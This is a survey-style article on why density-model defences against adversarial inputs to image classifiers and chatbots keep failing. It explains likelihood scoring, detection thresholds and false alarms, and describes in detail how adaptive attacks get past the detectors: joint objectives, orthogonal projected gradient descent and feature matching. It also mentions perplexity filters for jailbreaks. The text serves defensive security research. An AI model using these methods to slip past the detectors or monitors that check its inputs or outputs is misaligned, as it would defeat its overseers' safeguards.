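# Why density-model defences against adversarial inputs have often failed in vision and language models

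## Adversarial inputs, density models and detection thresholds

A density-model defence protects a machine-learning system by estimating how probable each input is and rejecting or repairing improbable ones before the system acts on them. The estimate comes from a density model, a second model that has learned from ordinary data which images or texts are common. Researchers have tried such defences on image classifiers since about 2017, and later on chatbots. The defences often stop attackers who ignore them, but attackers who take them into account have repeatedly found inputs that look probable and still cause errors.

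### Inputs that cause errors

A classifier takes an input and picks a label for it from a fixed list. Most image classifiers are neural networks, which are long chains of simple arithmetic with adjustable numbers called weights. Training tunes the weights until the network's outputs agree with labelled examples. The network computes a score called a logit for each label, and the classifier picks the label with the largest logit. Much of the research uses CIFAR-10, a collection of 60,000 colour photographs in ten classes such as truck and airplane. Each photograph is 32 by 32 pixels, and each pixel has a red, a green and a blue value between 0 and 255, so an image is a list of 32 × 32 × 3 = 3,072 whole numbers.

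An adversarial input is one that an attacker has chosen or altered so that a model makes a mistake on it. For images, this definition needs a limit on the alteration, because an attacker could otherwise paint an airplane over a truck, and "airplane" would then be the right answer. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019), in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, describe the usual limit, under which the attacker starts from a natural image and may change each pixel value by at most a fixed amount, epsilon (ε). With ε = 8, a value of 100 can end up anywhere from 92 to 108. That change is about 3% of the 0–255 scale, which people barely notice. But the attacker can change all 3,072 values in a 32×32 color image at once, which gives up to $17^{3072}$ possible images, a number with about 3,780 digits. Carlini and colleagues acknowledge that real attackers face no such limit, but defend it as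 a minimum test because a model that fails under it will almost certainly fail under more realistic conditions too.

Picking among those images at random achieves little: Song, Nowozin and colleagues (2017), in *PixelDefend*, found that random changes of this size did not hurt accuracy in the way that chosen ones did. The efficient method borrows the machinery of training. Training computes the gradient of the error with respect to the weights, meaning how the error would respond to a tiny change in each weight, and adjusts the weights to reduce it. The attacker leaves the weights alone and computes a gradient with respect to the pixel values. Uesato, O'Donoghue and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks*, write the quantity to push down as a margin,

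$$J(x) = m_y(x) - \max_{j \neq y} m_j(x),$$

where $m_j(x)$ is the logit for label $j$ and $y$ is the correct label. $J$ is negative when the classifier is wrong. The attack repeats two moves. It shifts the image a small step in a direction that lowers $J$, then pulls back any pixel value that has strayed more than ε from where it started. The name for this is projected gradient descent. In the version that Song and colleagues ran with ε = 8, the attack takes ten steps of one unit each. On ImageNet, a much larger photograph collection, Uesato and colleagues needed only ε = 2 to bring an undefended classifier down to 0% accuracy.

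Robust accuracy is a model's accuracy on test inputs that a stated attack has altered within a stated limit. The measured figure is an upper bound on accuracy under the worst permitted changes, because nobody can search all the permitted images and a better attack may lower the figure.

The typical attack on a language model is a jailbreak, a prompt that gets a chatbot to produce something it would otherwise refuse. A language model processes and generates text as tokens (words or pieces of words). Unlike pixel values, tokens have no scale from 0 to 255, so ε has no obvious counterpart. The attacker can use any prompt that still conveys the harmful request.

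### What a density model computes

Suppose that natural inputs come from some unknown probability distribution. Its density at a point $x$ is the probability per unit of volume around $x$. Adding up the density over a region gives the probability that an input falls there, and adding it up over the whole space gives 1. A density can exceed 1, and rescaling the axes changes its value. Digital images and texts take only discrete values, so a model can also assign them probabilities directly. Densities and probabilities are usually too extreme to handle directly, so researchers use their logarithm, called the log-likelihood, which is higher for inputs that are more expected under the model.

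The standard way to train a density model is to raise its average log-likelihood on the training data. *The Principles of Diffusion Models* (2025), a survey of generative models, shows that this is equivalent to minimising the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far the model's distribution is from the true one. Training evaluates the model's density only at the training points. It constrains the density elsewhere indirectly, through the model's design and the requirement that total probability equal 1.

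Several families of model exist, and they differ in what sort of number they deliver. A kernel density estimate puts a small bump on every training example and adds up the heights of the bumps at the new input. The version that Carlini and Wagner (2017) examined in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected* measures distances inside the classifier, between the activations of its last hidden layer, and uses only the training examples that carry the label the classifier has just chosen. An autoregressive model splits the input into an ordered list and multiplies conditional probabilities:

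$$p(x) = \prod_i p(x_i \mid x_1, \dots, x_{i-1}).$$

PixelCNN assigns probability to an image one pixel at a time, row by row, and language models do the same for text, one token at a time. A normalizing flow is a reversible transformation between data and Gaussian noise. It scores an input by mapping it back to the noise, computing the Gaussian density there, and correcting for how much the transformation stretched or squeezed space.

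All three give the exact density that the model assigns, but this may be far from the true density.

A variational autoencoder generates an input from a short hidden code. Computing the input's exact density would require summing over every possible code, which is infeasible. Instead, a second network, the encoder, estimates which codes are plausible for that input, and the model uses this estimate to compute a lower bound on the log-likelihood. The gap between the bound and the true log-likelihood equals the encoder's error on that input. An input can therefore score badly because the encoder's estimate is poor, even when the model assigns it a reasonable probability.

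Diffusion models, which learn to turn noise into data by removing the noise in small steps, give a similar bound on the likelihood. *Score-Based Generative Modeling through Stochastic Differential Equations* (2020) introduced a deterministic equation whose solution maps an image to noise and back, much like a flow, and gives the model's likelihood directly rather than a bound on it. This likelihood is also usually called "exact", but a computer has to solve the equation numerically, which introduces some error.

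An energy-based model uses a score that need not integrate to 1 over all inputs. A network assigns each input an energy $E(x)$, and the density is $e^{-E(x)}/Z$, where the constant $Z$ is the integral of $e^{-E(x)}$ over all possible inputs. $Z$ cannot be computed in practice, so only the unnormalised score $e^{-E(x)}$ is available. This hardly matters for rejecting inputs, because $Z$ is the same for every input and cancels when two inputs are compared. Generative adversarial networks, a popular family of image generators, produce samples but define no explicit density.

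### Bits and perplexity

Papers on images usually report bits per dimension, the negative log-likelihood in base 2 divided by the number of pixel values. A lower value means the model gives the image a higher probability. The PixelCNN that Uesato and colleagues used averages 3.02 bits per dimension on CIFAR-10's test images. Each image has 3,072 pixel values, so this is about 9,280 bits per image, or a probability of roughly $2^{-9280}$. A model that treated all pixel values as equally likely would assign 8 bits to each value, or 24,576 bits per image.

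A difference of 0.1 bits per dimension adds up to 307 bits over a whole image, a factor of $2^{307}$ in probability. Legitimate images vary by far more than that. To reject only 1% of natural images, Uesato and colleagues had to set their cut-off at 4.68 bits per dimension, or about 14,380 bits per image. An image at that cut-off is about $2^{5100}$ times less probable than one with the average score.

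Models that output densities need a correction before their scores can be compared with those of models that output probabilities. *StAD* (2026), a paper on computing diffusion likelihoods faster, uses pixel values from −1 to 1, so each of the 256 levels has a width of 2/256, or $2^{-7}$, and the conversion to bits per dimension adds 7. A score can also change considerably depending on whether it comes from the bound or the equation. For one early diffusion model on CIFAR-10, the published bounds were 3.70 and 3.75 bits per dimension, depending on the training objective, while *Score-Based Generative Modeling through Stochastic Differential Equations* reports 3.28 from the equation, a gap of at least 1,290 bits per image. The comparison is slightly unfair because the bounds apply to whole-number pixel values and the 3.28 applies to values with a little uniform noise added.

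For text the usual unit is perplexity. If a text has $N$ tokens,

$$\text{perplexity} = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \ln p(x_i \mid x_1, \dots, x_{i-1})\right).$$

Jurafsky and Martin (2025), in *N-gram Language Models*, give probabilities from a model of restaurant queries that predicts each word from only the one before it. The five tokens of "i want english food", including the end-of-sentence marker, have probabilities of 0.25, 0.33, 0.0011, 0.5 and 0.68. Their negative natural logarithms are 1.39, 1.11, 6.81, 0.69 and 0.39, which sum to 10.39 and average 2.08. The perplexity is $e^{2.08}$, or about 8, so the sentence was on average as hard to predict as choosing among eight equally likely tokens at each step. Two thirds of the total comes from "english", which rarely follows "want" in that data. In a longer text, ordinary tokens would reduce the effect of one such word on the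 average, so some filters compute perplexity over short windows of a prompt.

### Thresholds and false alarms

A detector rejects every input whose score crosses a threshold. Its true positive rate is the share of adversarial inputs it rejects, and its false positive rate is the share of legitimate inputs it rejects. Moving the threshold to raise the true positive rate also tends to raise the false positive rate.

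The defender normally fixes the false positive rate first, say at 1%, then scores a set of legitimate inputs and sets the threshold so that 1% of them would be rejected. Song and colleagues do something equivalent with ranks. They count how many training images have a likelihood no higher than the new image's, and treat a very low count as suspicious. With CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images, a 1% rule rejects any image that ranks among the lowest 500 or so.

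When attacks are rare, a detector with a 1% false positive rate can reject far more legitimate inputs than attacks. If a service receives a million legitimate inputs and 1,000 attacks a day, the detector rejects 10,000 legitimate inputs daily. Even if it catches every attack, attacks make up only about 9% of its 11,000 rejections. For attacks to make up half of the rejections, the false positive rate would have to fall to 0.1%, or lower if the detector misses some attacks.

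Overall accuracy is a poor measure of a detector, and a popular summary, the area under the ROC curve (AUROC), can mislead. The ROC curve plots the true positive rate against the false positive rate for every possible threshold. The area under it equals the chance that a random attack looks more suspicious than a random legitimate input, and it gives weight to thresholds that no real service could tolerate. *Beyond AUROC* (Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues, 2026) tested a detector that reads a language model's internal activations. Against one family of jailbreaks, the detector had a high AUROC of 0.942, but it caught only 11.4% of them at a false positive rate of 5.4%. At 7.6%, it caught all of them. Carlini and Wagner had already asked in 2017 for the true positive rate at a 1% false positive rate. Practice is looser. For example, *Learning to Verify* (2026), a paper on image detectors,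 sets its thresholds to reject 5% of clean images.

A threshold's false-positive rate also holds only for inputs like those used to set it. Tehabsim and colleagues tuned a windowed perplexity filter to reject 5% of a curated set of instructions, then ran it on legitimate prompts from real chatbot users. It rejected 12% to 17% of them, depending on the model and the collection of prompts. Chance could explain part of the gap, because they tuned on only 200 prompts and the cut-off therefore depended on the ten highest scores, but most of their detectors exceeded the target rate by more than chance would explain. When they retuned the perplexity filter to a 1% false-positive rate on real traffic, it caught between 9% and 17% of jailbreaks, averaged over twelve families, even though none of the jailbreaks had been adapted to evade it.

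### What the attacker knows

An unaware attacker targets the classifier without accounting for the defence. An adaptive attacker knows about the defence and searches for inputs that defeat both it and the classifier. Either kind of attacker may have white-box access, which includes the model's weights and lets them compute gradients, or black-box access, which only lets them submit inputs and observe some of the output. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), which tests defences for language models, treats attackers who can also see the model's logits as a separate category. It assumes all attackers have ample computing power because it evaluates whether a defence works, not how much computing power is needed to break it.

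People often confuse awareness with access. Song and colleagues describe their attacks as white-box, which is accurate with respect to the classifier. But the attacks in their detection experiments did not account for the PixelCNN, so the attacker counts as unaware. Conversely, *On the Robustness of the CVPR 2018 White-Box Adversarial Example Defenses* (2018) points out that a black-box attacker may know that a defence is in place and lack only its exact parameters.

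Hiding a model's parameters gives the defender only limited protection. An attacker can train a substitute model on similar data, craft adversarial inputs against it, and submit them to the real target. Carlini and Wagner did this to an undefended classifier of handwritten digits and succeeded 98% of the time, although the changes had to be about two and a half times as large as with direct access. An attacker who can query the real model and see its scores can also estimate the gradient by making small changes to the input in random directions and measuring how the scores change.

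Kerckhoffs' principle, a long-standing rule in security engineering, is to assume that the attacker knows how the system works and to keep secret only something small and replaceable, like a cryptographic key. Carlini and colleagues apply it to machine learning and conclude that stopping an attacker who is unaware of the defence is a bare minimum and does not show how the defence will hold up later. A density model is a convenient target for an adaptive attacker with white-box access because its score usually has a gradient too, so the attacker can add that score to $J$ and reduce the sum.

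## The argument for rejecting improbable inputs

The case for density-model defences began when Song and colleagues scored adversarial versions of CIFAR-10 photographs with a PixelCNN and found that the known attacks systematically lowered the log-likelihood, even with ε as small as 8.

An adversarial image that fools one classifier often fools others, so the cause can't be entirely specific to one network. Song and colleagues propose that classifiers trained on the same data share its gaps. None of them had examples to learn from in regions where natural images almost never fall, so all of them are likely to make mistakes there.

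Feinman, Curtin and colleagues (2017) reach a similar conclusion through geometry in *Detecting Adversarial Samples from Artifacts*. Many researchers believe that natural images lie on or near a thin region of the space of possible images, called the data manifold. Moving along the manifold can turn a picture of one thing into a picture of another. An attacker's small change leaves the content as it was, so Feinman and colleagues infer that it must push the image off the manifold. The inference is loose, because some movements along the manifold, such as a slight change in the light on a truck, also leave the content unchanged.

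### Three premises

Measurements on known attacks are not enough for a defender, because the next attacker may use another method. The defender needs a claim about every input that an attacker could submit. Write $p(x)$ for the true density of natural inputs, $q(x)$ for the density model's estimate, and $\tau$ for the threshold below which the detector rejects an input. The claim then follows from three premises:

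1. Inputs that fool the classifier are improbable. Every such input within the attacker's reach has $p(x) \leq a$, for some low level $a$.
2. The learned density is low wherever the true density is low. At every $x$ with $p(x) \leq a$, the model gives $q(x) \leq b$.
3. The drop in score exceeds the spread among legitimate inputs. The level $b$ lies below $\tau$, even though $\tau$ is low enough that only 1% of legitimate inputs, say, score under it.

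Together these imply $q(x) \leq b < \tau$ for every input that fools the classifier, so the detector rejects them all. The argument is valid, but the "every" and "wherever" in its premises must be literally true. An attacker needs to find only one exception, and an average over known attacks can't rule one out.

Premise 1 fails if the attacker can produce an input that is as probable as ordinary ones but that the classifier gets wrong. Song and colleagues' classifier mislabelled 8% of natural test images, so such inputs exist, but they are fairly harmless as long as an attacker can't turn an image of their choice into one. Testing this premise on photographs is hard because nobody knows $p$.

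Premise 2 fails if the model gives a high score to an input that rarely occurs naturally. This is easier to test, since anyone can give the model strange images and check the scores. Li, Bradshaw and Sharma (2019) acknowledge in a footnote to *Are Generative Classifiers More Robust to Adversarial Attacks?* that other researchers had already found outliers that generative models fail to detect.

Premise 3 can fail even if every attack lowers the score. At the 1% cut-off that Uesato and colleagues set for their PixelCNN, an attack could lower an average image's score by 1.6 bits per dimension and the defence would still accept the image.

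Li and colleagues strengthen the argument by including the label. Suppose a classifier labels an adversarial picture of a cat as "dog". The picture may be probable as an image, but it is improbable as a picture of a dog. A detector can therefore score the image and the predicted label together, using $q(x, y)$ in place of $q(x)$. Premise 1 then holds almost by definition, because if the image were a probable picture of a dog, "dog" would be a correct answer, or at least a defensible one for an ambiguous image. The argument now depends mainly on premise 2, since the learned density has to be accurate for every combination of image and label that an attacker can produce, and a model that accurate could classify the images itself.

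### A detector that needs no attacks

The obvious alternative in 2017 was to train a second network to tell adversarial inputs from legitimate ones. Feinman and colleagues objected that the detector would learn only about the attacks in its training set, and that nobody knows how much of the full range of attacks those cover. Carlini and Wagner rebuilt one such detector, which caught simple attacks 99% of the time. Against a stronger attack, the best version they could train caught 81% and also rejected 28% of legitimate images.

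A density model learns from clean data alone. Song and colleagues trained their PixelCNN without using the attacks or the classifier, so a defender could put it in front of a system already in use or combine it with other defences. If the three premises held, it would also work against attacks not yet invented.

The idea is still current. In *USAD*, Zhou, Tian and colleagues (2026) want a detector that depends on neither the model nor the attack. They treat it as well established that adversarial images lie off the manifold of clean data, and their detector looks for the change in spread that this should cause among the classifier's internal features. It needs no examples of attacks, but it does use the classifier. They acknowledge that their test detects a difference between distributions rather than an attack as such. A harmless change in the incoming images can therefore also set it off.

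### The rank test on pixels

Song and colleagues turned the PixelCNN's score into a statistical test. Its null hypothesis is that the new image comes from the same distribution as the training images. The test starts from the rank described earlier. If $T$ of the $N$ training images have a likelihood no higher than the new image's, the test gives

$$p\text{-value} = \frac{T+1}{N+1}.$$

If the null hypothesis is true, the new image is equally likely to have any rank, so its p-value will be 0.01 or less about 1% of the time. This holds whatever the shape of the score distribution, even if the density model is useless. Rejecting images with low p-values therefore controls the rate of false alarms but does not guarantee that attacks will be detected.

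The ranking could be flawed because the PixelCNN was trained on the same images that new inputs are ranked against, which could inflate those images' scores relative to any new image. Song and colleagues checked this with clean test images and found that the images' p-values were almost evenly spread between 0 and 1, as expected if training had not inflated the scores.

A density test can be applied to a single input. *On the (Statistical) Detection of Adversarial Examples* (Grosse, Manoharan and colleagues, 2017) described an earlier test that compared two groups of inputs and, for most datasets and models, needed about 50 adversarial ones for a confident result. Carlini and Wagner found that a test of this kind failed to detect their attack on CIFAR-10 even with 10,000 images.

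Song and colleagues tried the rank test on random noise and four attacks, all with ε = 8. The table shows the test's performance alongside the undefended classifier's accuracy on the same kinds of image.

| Change to the image | Method | Classifier's accuracy | Separation from clean images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random noise | Random shift of every pixel value | 87% | Strong |
| Fast gradient sign method | One full-size step that raises the error | 15% | Strong |
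| Basic iterative method | Ten small steps of the same kind | 0% | Strong |
| DeepFool | Repeated steps towards the nearest estimated class boundary | 6% | Weaker |
| Carlini–Wagner | Search for the smallest change that works | 0% | Weaker |

DeepFool and Carlini–Wagner images still had p-values clearly different from those of clean images, but the test worked better on the other three rows. Both attacks look for small changes, which disturb the likelihood less, yet they did about as much damage as the iterative method. This counts against premise 3, because an attacker could narrow the gap in scores just by keeping the change small, without considering the detector.

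The PixelCNN gave 9,874 of 10,000 images with random noise more than 4.5 bits per dimension, against 175 of 10,000 clean ones, yet the classifier got 87% of the noisy images right. Those correctly classified images don't contradict the argument, which is only that inputs that fool the classifier are improbable. But they suggest that the PixelCNN may give adversarial images low probability because of noise that current attacks happen to leave behind, and a different attack might leave less of it.

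Song and colleagues reply that the classifier's tolerance of noise is a lucky feature of its design, which the training data did not guarantee. They define a second classifier that gives the same label as the first for images below 4.5 bits per dimension and a random label for images above it. They calculate that it would be 90.6% accurate on clean images and 11.0% accurate on noisy ones. So two classifiers can do about equally well on ordinary images and very differently on improbable ones. I think this is a good reason for caution about improbable inputs, but it leaves open whether probable inputs are safe.

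The test is also one-sided, so an image with an unusually high likelihood gets a p-value near 1 and passes. Song and colleagues note that the PixelCNN easily reveals changes that make an image less probable, but not those that make it more probable.

### Reject, repair or classify

Rejecting inputs is one of three ways to use a density model as a defence. The second is purification, which moves an input towards something more probable before classifying it, and was the main purpose of PixelDefend. The third is to replace the classifier with a generative classifier, which learns how probable an image is for each label and picks the label under which the image is most probable.

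A density model can score either the raw input or the features that a classifier computes from it. Li and colleagues tried both, using variational autoencoders as generative classifiers. On raw pixels, two of their designs correctly classified fewer than half of CIFAR-10's clean test images, so the researchers switched to the easier task of telling airplanes from frogs. Even on that task, their density-based detectors missed attacks that changed pixel values by a tenth of the full range, a visible change. When the researchers instead gave the models features from the middle of an ordinary image classifier, accuracy on all ten classes rose to about 90%, and the detector that scores image and label together worked much better.

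Features help because they leave out much of the pixel detail that is irrelevant to the label, but they also make the detector depend on the classifier. If the network maps a strange image to the same features as a natural one, both images get the same score, however improbable the strange one is.

### Density in the classifier's features

Feinman and colleagues had already estimated density in feature space, using the kernel density estimate that Carlini and Wagner later examined. They chose the last hidden layer because they expected each class to form a simpler shape there than in pixel space. As an iterative attack alters an image of a handwritten digit, the image's density under the true class falls and its density under the wrong class rises, but they expected the image to stop short of the wrong class's manifold.

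They also saw that an adversarial image might end up very near the wrong class's manifold, where its density would look normal. To catch such images, they ran the network 50 times with random units switched off and measured how much its outputs varied. A logistic regression combined this measure with density, giving an AUROC of 0.926 on handwritten digits, 0.902 on photographs of house numbers and 0.855 on CIFAR-10. The 85–93% in the paper's abstract refers to these combined results, not to density alone. The regression had also trained on examples of every attack in the test, so the detector lost part of the original appeal of rejecting improbable inputs.

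The evidence for the density signal is mixed. Feinman and colleagues found that a Carlini–Wagner attack lowered the density of 92% of CIFAR-10 images. When Carlini and Wagner tested an attacker who was unaware of the detector, 80% of their adversarial images had a higher density than the originals. The two teams used different classifiers and different versions of the attack. Feinman and colleagues' version changes few pixels, while Carlini and Wagner's keeps the overall distance from the original image small. Because the signal reversed between two versions of one attack, these results give little support to a claim about all attacks.

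Lee, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks*, introduced what became the standard detector of this type. It fits a Gaussian to the features $f(x)$ of each class, with a separate mean $\mu_c$ for each class $c$ and one covariance matrix $\Sigma$ for all of them. The score is

$$M(x) = \max_c \left[-(f(x)-\mu_c)^\top \Sigma^{-1}(f(x)-\mu_c)\right],$$

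which is minus the squared Mahalanobis distance to the closest class. This distance counts a deviation for less in directions where the features normally vary a lot. Apart from constants, $M(x)$ is the log-density under the closest Gaussian.

Lee and colleagues justify the Gaussians by showing that these lead to the same formula for label probabilities as an ordinary classifier's last layer. They also found that choosing the closest class mean was about as accurate as the original classifier. Neither result provides much evidence about premise 2. Multiplying the density of every class by the same function of the features leaves the label probabilities unchanged, so a model can rank the labels correctly and still be badly wrong about which inputs are rare.

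The full detector first shifts the input slightly in the direction that raises $M$, which Lee and colleagues found widened the gap between normal and abnormal inputs. It then takes a weighted sum of scores from several layers, with weights from a logistic regression that again needs adversarial examples. To test how well the detector generalises to new attacks, they also fitted the regression using adversarial examples from the fast gradient sign method alone. The AUROCs below are for one CIFAR-10 classifier, and the comparison detector combines kernel density with the classifier's confidence.

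| Attack | Kernel density, fitted on this attack | Kernel density, fitted on fast gradient sign | Mahalanobis, fitted on this attack | Mahalanobis, fitted on fast gradient sign |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic iterative method | 0.823 | 0.162 | 0.996 | 0.989 |
| DeepFool | 0.811 | 0.768 | 0.916 | 0.781 |
| Carlini–Wagner | 0.559 | 0.563 | 0.958 | 0.939 |

The Mahalanobis detector was clearly better, and it mostly kept its performance on attacks that were new to it, except DeepFool. The kernel-density combination did little better than chance on Carlini–Wagner images. Its score of 0.162 on the iterative method was worse than chance, meaning it usually ranked adversarial images as safer than legitimate ones.

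The paper's introduction overstates one result. It says the share of Carlini–Wagner attacks caught at a 5% false positive rate rose from 82.9% to 95.8%, but the results section reports these figures as AUROCs and gives the first as 82.2%. A detector's AUROC can be much higher than the share it catches at that false positive rate. When the same detector had to tell house numbers from CIFAR-10 images, its AUROC was 95.5%, but it caught only 75.8% at a 5% false positive rate.

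### The missing attacker

All these detection results come from attacks aimed at the classifier alone. In an appendix, Li and colleagues tried attacking both classifier and detector, and found that this lowered the detection rate but also let the classifier get more images right. Song and colleagues attacked their repair procedure without success, but did not report an attack on the rank test. They expected such attacks to be difficult because the PixelCNN and the classifier are trained separately, so the changes that raise an image's likelihood should have little to do with the changes that cause a mistake. Unrelated goals can still be compatible, however, and the original experiments left open whether an attacker could search for a wrong label and a normal score at the same time. Joe, Hamm and colleagues (2020) later tested the Mahalanobis detector in *Learning to Separate Clusters of Adversarial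 Representations for Robust Adversarial Detection*, and reported that adaptive attacks with changes of about ε = 8 beat both it and the classifier on at least 98% of CIFAR-10 images.

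## Images that fool the classifier and the density model together

An attacker who knows about a density detector needs an image that the classifier mislabels and the density model scores above the threshold. In the notation used so far, the altered image $x'$ succeeds if

$$J(x') < 0 \quad\text{and}\quad \log q(x') \geq \log \tau,$$

and if none of its pixel values differs from the original image $x$ by more than ε.

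Gradient descent lowers a single number, so the attacker has to merge the two conditions. Uesato and colleagues did this by adding the negative log-likelihood to the margin:

$$\min_{x'}\; J(x') + \lambda\,\bigl(-\log q(x')\bigr) \quad\text{subject to}\quad |x'_i - x_i| \leq \varepsilon \text{ for every } i.$$

The weight λ sets how much evading the detector counts in the sum, and λ = 0 gives the attack that someone unaware of the detector would run. Evading the detector adds only one term to the quantity the attacker was already minimising, so the attacker can run projected gradient descent on the sum as before.

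### Why the search is feasible

The attacker can compute gradients for a PixelCNN just as for a classifier, since both are neural networks. In experiments by Song and colleagues, gradient steps meant to raise the likelihood lowered it, which gave some reason to doubt that an attack using these gradients would work. Uesato and colleagues rebuilt the repair procedure and found that the steps worked if the PixelCNN described each pixel value with a smooth curve over the brightness scale instead of 256 separate probabilities.

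Song and colleagues also expected the changes that raise an image's likelihood to be largely unrelated to those that make the classifier err. But in a space of 3,072 dimensions, this helps the attacker. Two unrelated directions are typically within a degree or two of a right angle, so a small step along one barely affects progress along the other.

The hard case is two gradients that point in nearly opposite directions. Bryniarski, Hingun and colleagues (2021), in *Evading Adversarial Example Detection Defenses with Orthogonal Projected Gradient Descent*, report that this often happens, and that each step then undoes the one before. Their remedy is to remove the part of one gradient that works against the other. If $g$ is the detector's score, with higher values more suspicious, the attacker steps against

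$$d = \nabla J - \frac{\nabla J \cdot \nabla g}{\|\nabla g\|^2}\,\nabla g.$$

A small step of this kind lowers $J$ and, to a first approximation, leaves $g$ unchanged. Even if the gradients are 170 degrees apart, the step still lowers $J$ about 17% as fast as a step of the same length chosen without regard to the detector. No such step exists only when the gradients are exactly opposite.

The attacker's image also only has to score above the PixelCNN's cut-off, which is far below the score of an average photograph, by about 5,100 bits.

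### The PixelCNN experiment

Uesato and colleagues tested both kinds of attacker on CIFAR-10 with ε = 8, using the cut-off of 4.68 bits per dimension that rejects 1% of natural images. The detector caught 99.7% of the adversarial images when projected gradient descent targeted the classifier alone, but 0% when the attack used the joint objective.

The adaptive images passed easily, because the PixelCNN gave them a higher likelihood than the natural photographs they came from. The likelihood rose this far because the attack's objective keeps rewarding increases after an image has passed. A defender might therefore add a second threshold to reject images whose likelihood is too high, but the attacker could then drop the likelihood term once the likelihood reaches an ordinary value.

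The attack did not lower the score at all, so premise 3 cannot be the only one that failed. If it were, the score would have fallen, but by less than the natural spread. Either these images are about as probable as ordinary photographs, which contradicts premise 1, or the PixelCNN assigns them too high a probability, which contradicts premise 2. We can't tell which from this experiment, because nobody knows the true density.

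Uesato and colleagues use "obscurity" to mean the gap between the damage the worst permitted change would do and the damage a particular attack does. A defence with high obscurity still has adversarial inputs, but the attack used to test it misses them. Nearly all of the detector's 99.7% was obscurity. Uesato and colleagues found the same problem in Song and colleagues' repair procedure, where a better attack cut accuracy from 75% to 10%.

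### Kernel density on digits and photographs

Carlini and Wagner had already run a joint attack in 2017, against Feinman and colleagues' kernel density detector. Let $h(x)$ be the output of the classifier's last hidden layer, and let $X_t$ be the training images with the label $t$ that the classifier has chosen. The score is

$$\mathrm{KDE}(x) = \frac{1}{|X_t|}\sum_{s \in X_t} \exp\left(-\frac{\|h(x)-h(s)\|^2}{\sigma^2}\right),$$

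where σ sets the width of the bump around each training image. (The paper prints the exponent without its minus sign, which would give the most distant images the highest scores.)

Their attack looks for the smallest change that works, so it has no fixed ε. It minimises

$$\|x'-x\|^2 + c\,\bigl[\ell(x') + \max(-\log \mathrm{KDE}(x') - m,\; 0)\bigr].$$

Here $\ell$ is a margin like $J$, but for a particular wrong label, and $m$ is the median of $-\log \mathrm{KDE}$ over the training images. The last term is zero once the image's estimated density is higher than that of half the training images, so the attack does not push the density any higher. Carlini and Wagner first fooled the classifier, then started from the resulting image and reduced the detector's term. Working in two stages let them use a different constant $c$ for each. To save time, they estimated the density from only 100 random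 training images.

On MNIST (small greyscale images of handwritten digits), the attack worked but needed larger changes. The average Euclidean distance from the original rose from 2.05 without the defence to 3.81 with it, where people begin to notice the change. On CIFAR-10, the attacker did not need to adapt, because 80% of ordinary adversarial images already had higher density scores than the originals.

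The detector's partial success on digits may not carry over to other images. Carlini and Wagner think that on digits it acts much like a nearest-neighbour classifier, which labels an image by the training images most similar to it. MNIST digits are also unusual because the pixels around the border are almost always exactly zero, and ordinary attacks leave slightly positive values there. In another of Carlini and Wagner's experiments, a different detector worked on MNIST because it picked up these values, but on CIFAR-10, which has no such border, the difference between natural and adversarial images disappeared. Even on MNIST, an attacker could evade this detector by changing only the patterns in which natural digits already vary.

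### The Mahalanobis detector and feature matching

Joe and colleagues attacked Lee and colleagues' Mahalanobis detector by adding its distance score to the classification loss. At about ε = 8, with the threshold set to reject 1% of clean CIFAR-10 images, the attack succeeded on 98% of images when it had to produce a specific wrong label and on 100% when any wrong label counted.

Moving the threshold would not have helped. When the attack could aim for any wrong label, the AUROC averaged over classes was 0.00, so the detector rated nearly every adversarial image as more normal than nearly every clean one. A detector that combined a variational autoencoder's reconstruction error with the distance to the nearest class did no better, and the attack beat it on 98% and 99% of images.

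Joe and colleagues also plotted adversarial digits in feature space, where the digits formed their own clusters that overlapped the legitimate images of the wrong class. Feinman and colleagues had expected adversarial images to stop short of the wrong class. A detector that measures distance to a class centre can't separate groups that overlap in this way.

An attacker can search directly for images that fool both models. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) pick a natural image $x_t$ from another class and adjust the adversarial input $x'$ to minimise $\|h(x')-h(x_t)\|^2$, where $h$ can be the features at an inner layer or the logits. If the match is close enough, any detector score computed from those features will look normal. The attacker doesn't need the detector's gradient, or a weight to balance fooling the classifier against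 fooling the detector.

Tramèr and colleagues tried feature matching on a detector that checks how much an image's logits change when the defender adds noise. The detector had a reported detection rate of 71%. Matching the logits of a natural image reduced the rate to 17% or less, and adding noise during the search reduced it to 0%. Feature matching also defeated the generative classifier that Li and colleagues had built on a classifier's features. Tramèr and colleagues expect the method to work less well against classifiers trained on adversarial images, because their logits are harder to match.

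### When a joint attack fails

A joint attack can fail because of a flaw in the attack, even when the defence is weak. Feinman and colleagues' detector also measured how much the network's output varied when random units were switched off. This measure still caught 60% of the adversarial images from Carlini and Wagner's first joint attack on it. They traced the failure to their own objective, whose terms varied so much in size that no single constant could balance them. With a better objective, they broke this defence too.

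Bryniarski and colleagues describe a more general problem with weighted sums, which they call perturbation waste. The attacker can change each pixel value only by a limited amount. If λ, the weight on evading the detector, is too large, the attack uses up those changes making the image look more normal to the detector, while the classifier still labels it correctly. If λ is too small, the attack keeps raising the classifier's confidence in the wrong label, while the detector still catches the image. The best weight may also change during the search, in which case no fixed value works throughout.

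Their simplest solution is to take a step to fool the classifier if it is still right, and otherwise a step to evade the detector. With this method and the orthogonal version above, they broke four published detectors that had survived earlier tests, reducing the classifiers' accuracy to 0% with a detection AUROC below 0.5. Against one detector, the attack success rate rose from a reported 2% to 100% at a 5% false positive rate. The four detectors rely on signals other than density, such as planted weaknesses meant to lure attackers, but the lesson about weak joint attacks also applies to density detectors.

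A sweep over λ shows how much this weight can matter. *TriScore* (2026) proposes a detector for unusual images that combines an energy score with two other signals. The detector computes the energy score from a classifier's logits, and some researchers interpret this score as an unnormalised density. The table gives the share of inputs that were both misclassified and undetected at a 5% false positive rate, for four image classifiers.

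| Classifier | λ = 0 (unaware attacker) | λ = 0.25 | λ = 0.5 | λ = 1 | λ = 2 | λ = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 77.0% | 96.0% | 95.3% | 70.7% | 26.2% | 24.2% |
| RegNet | 44.7% | 97.2% | 97.1% | 87.4% | 17.6% | 14.8% |
| ViT-B/16 | 33.2% | 82.4% | 86.5% | 80.6% | 24.7% | 20.2% |
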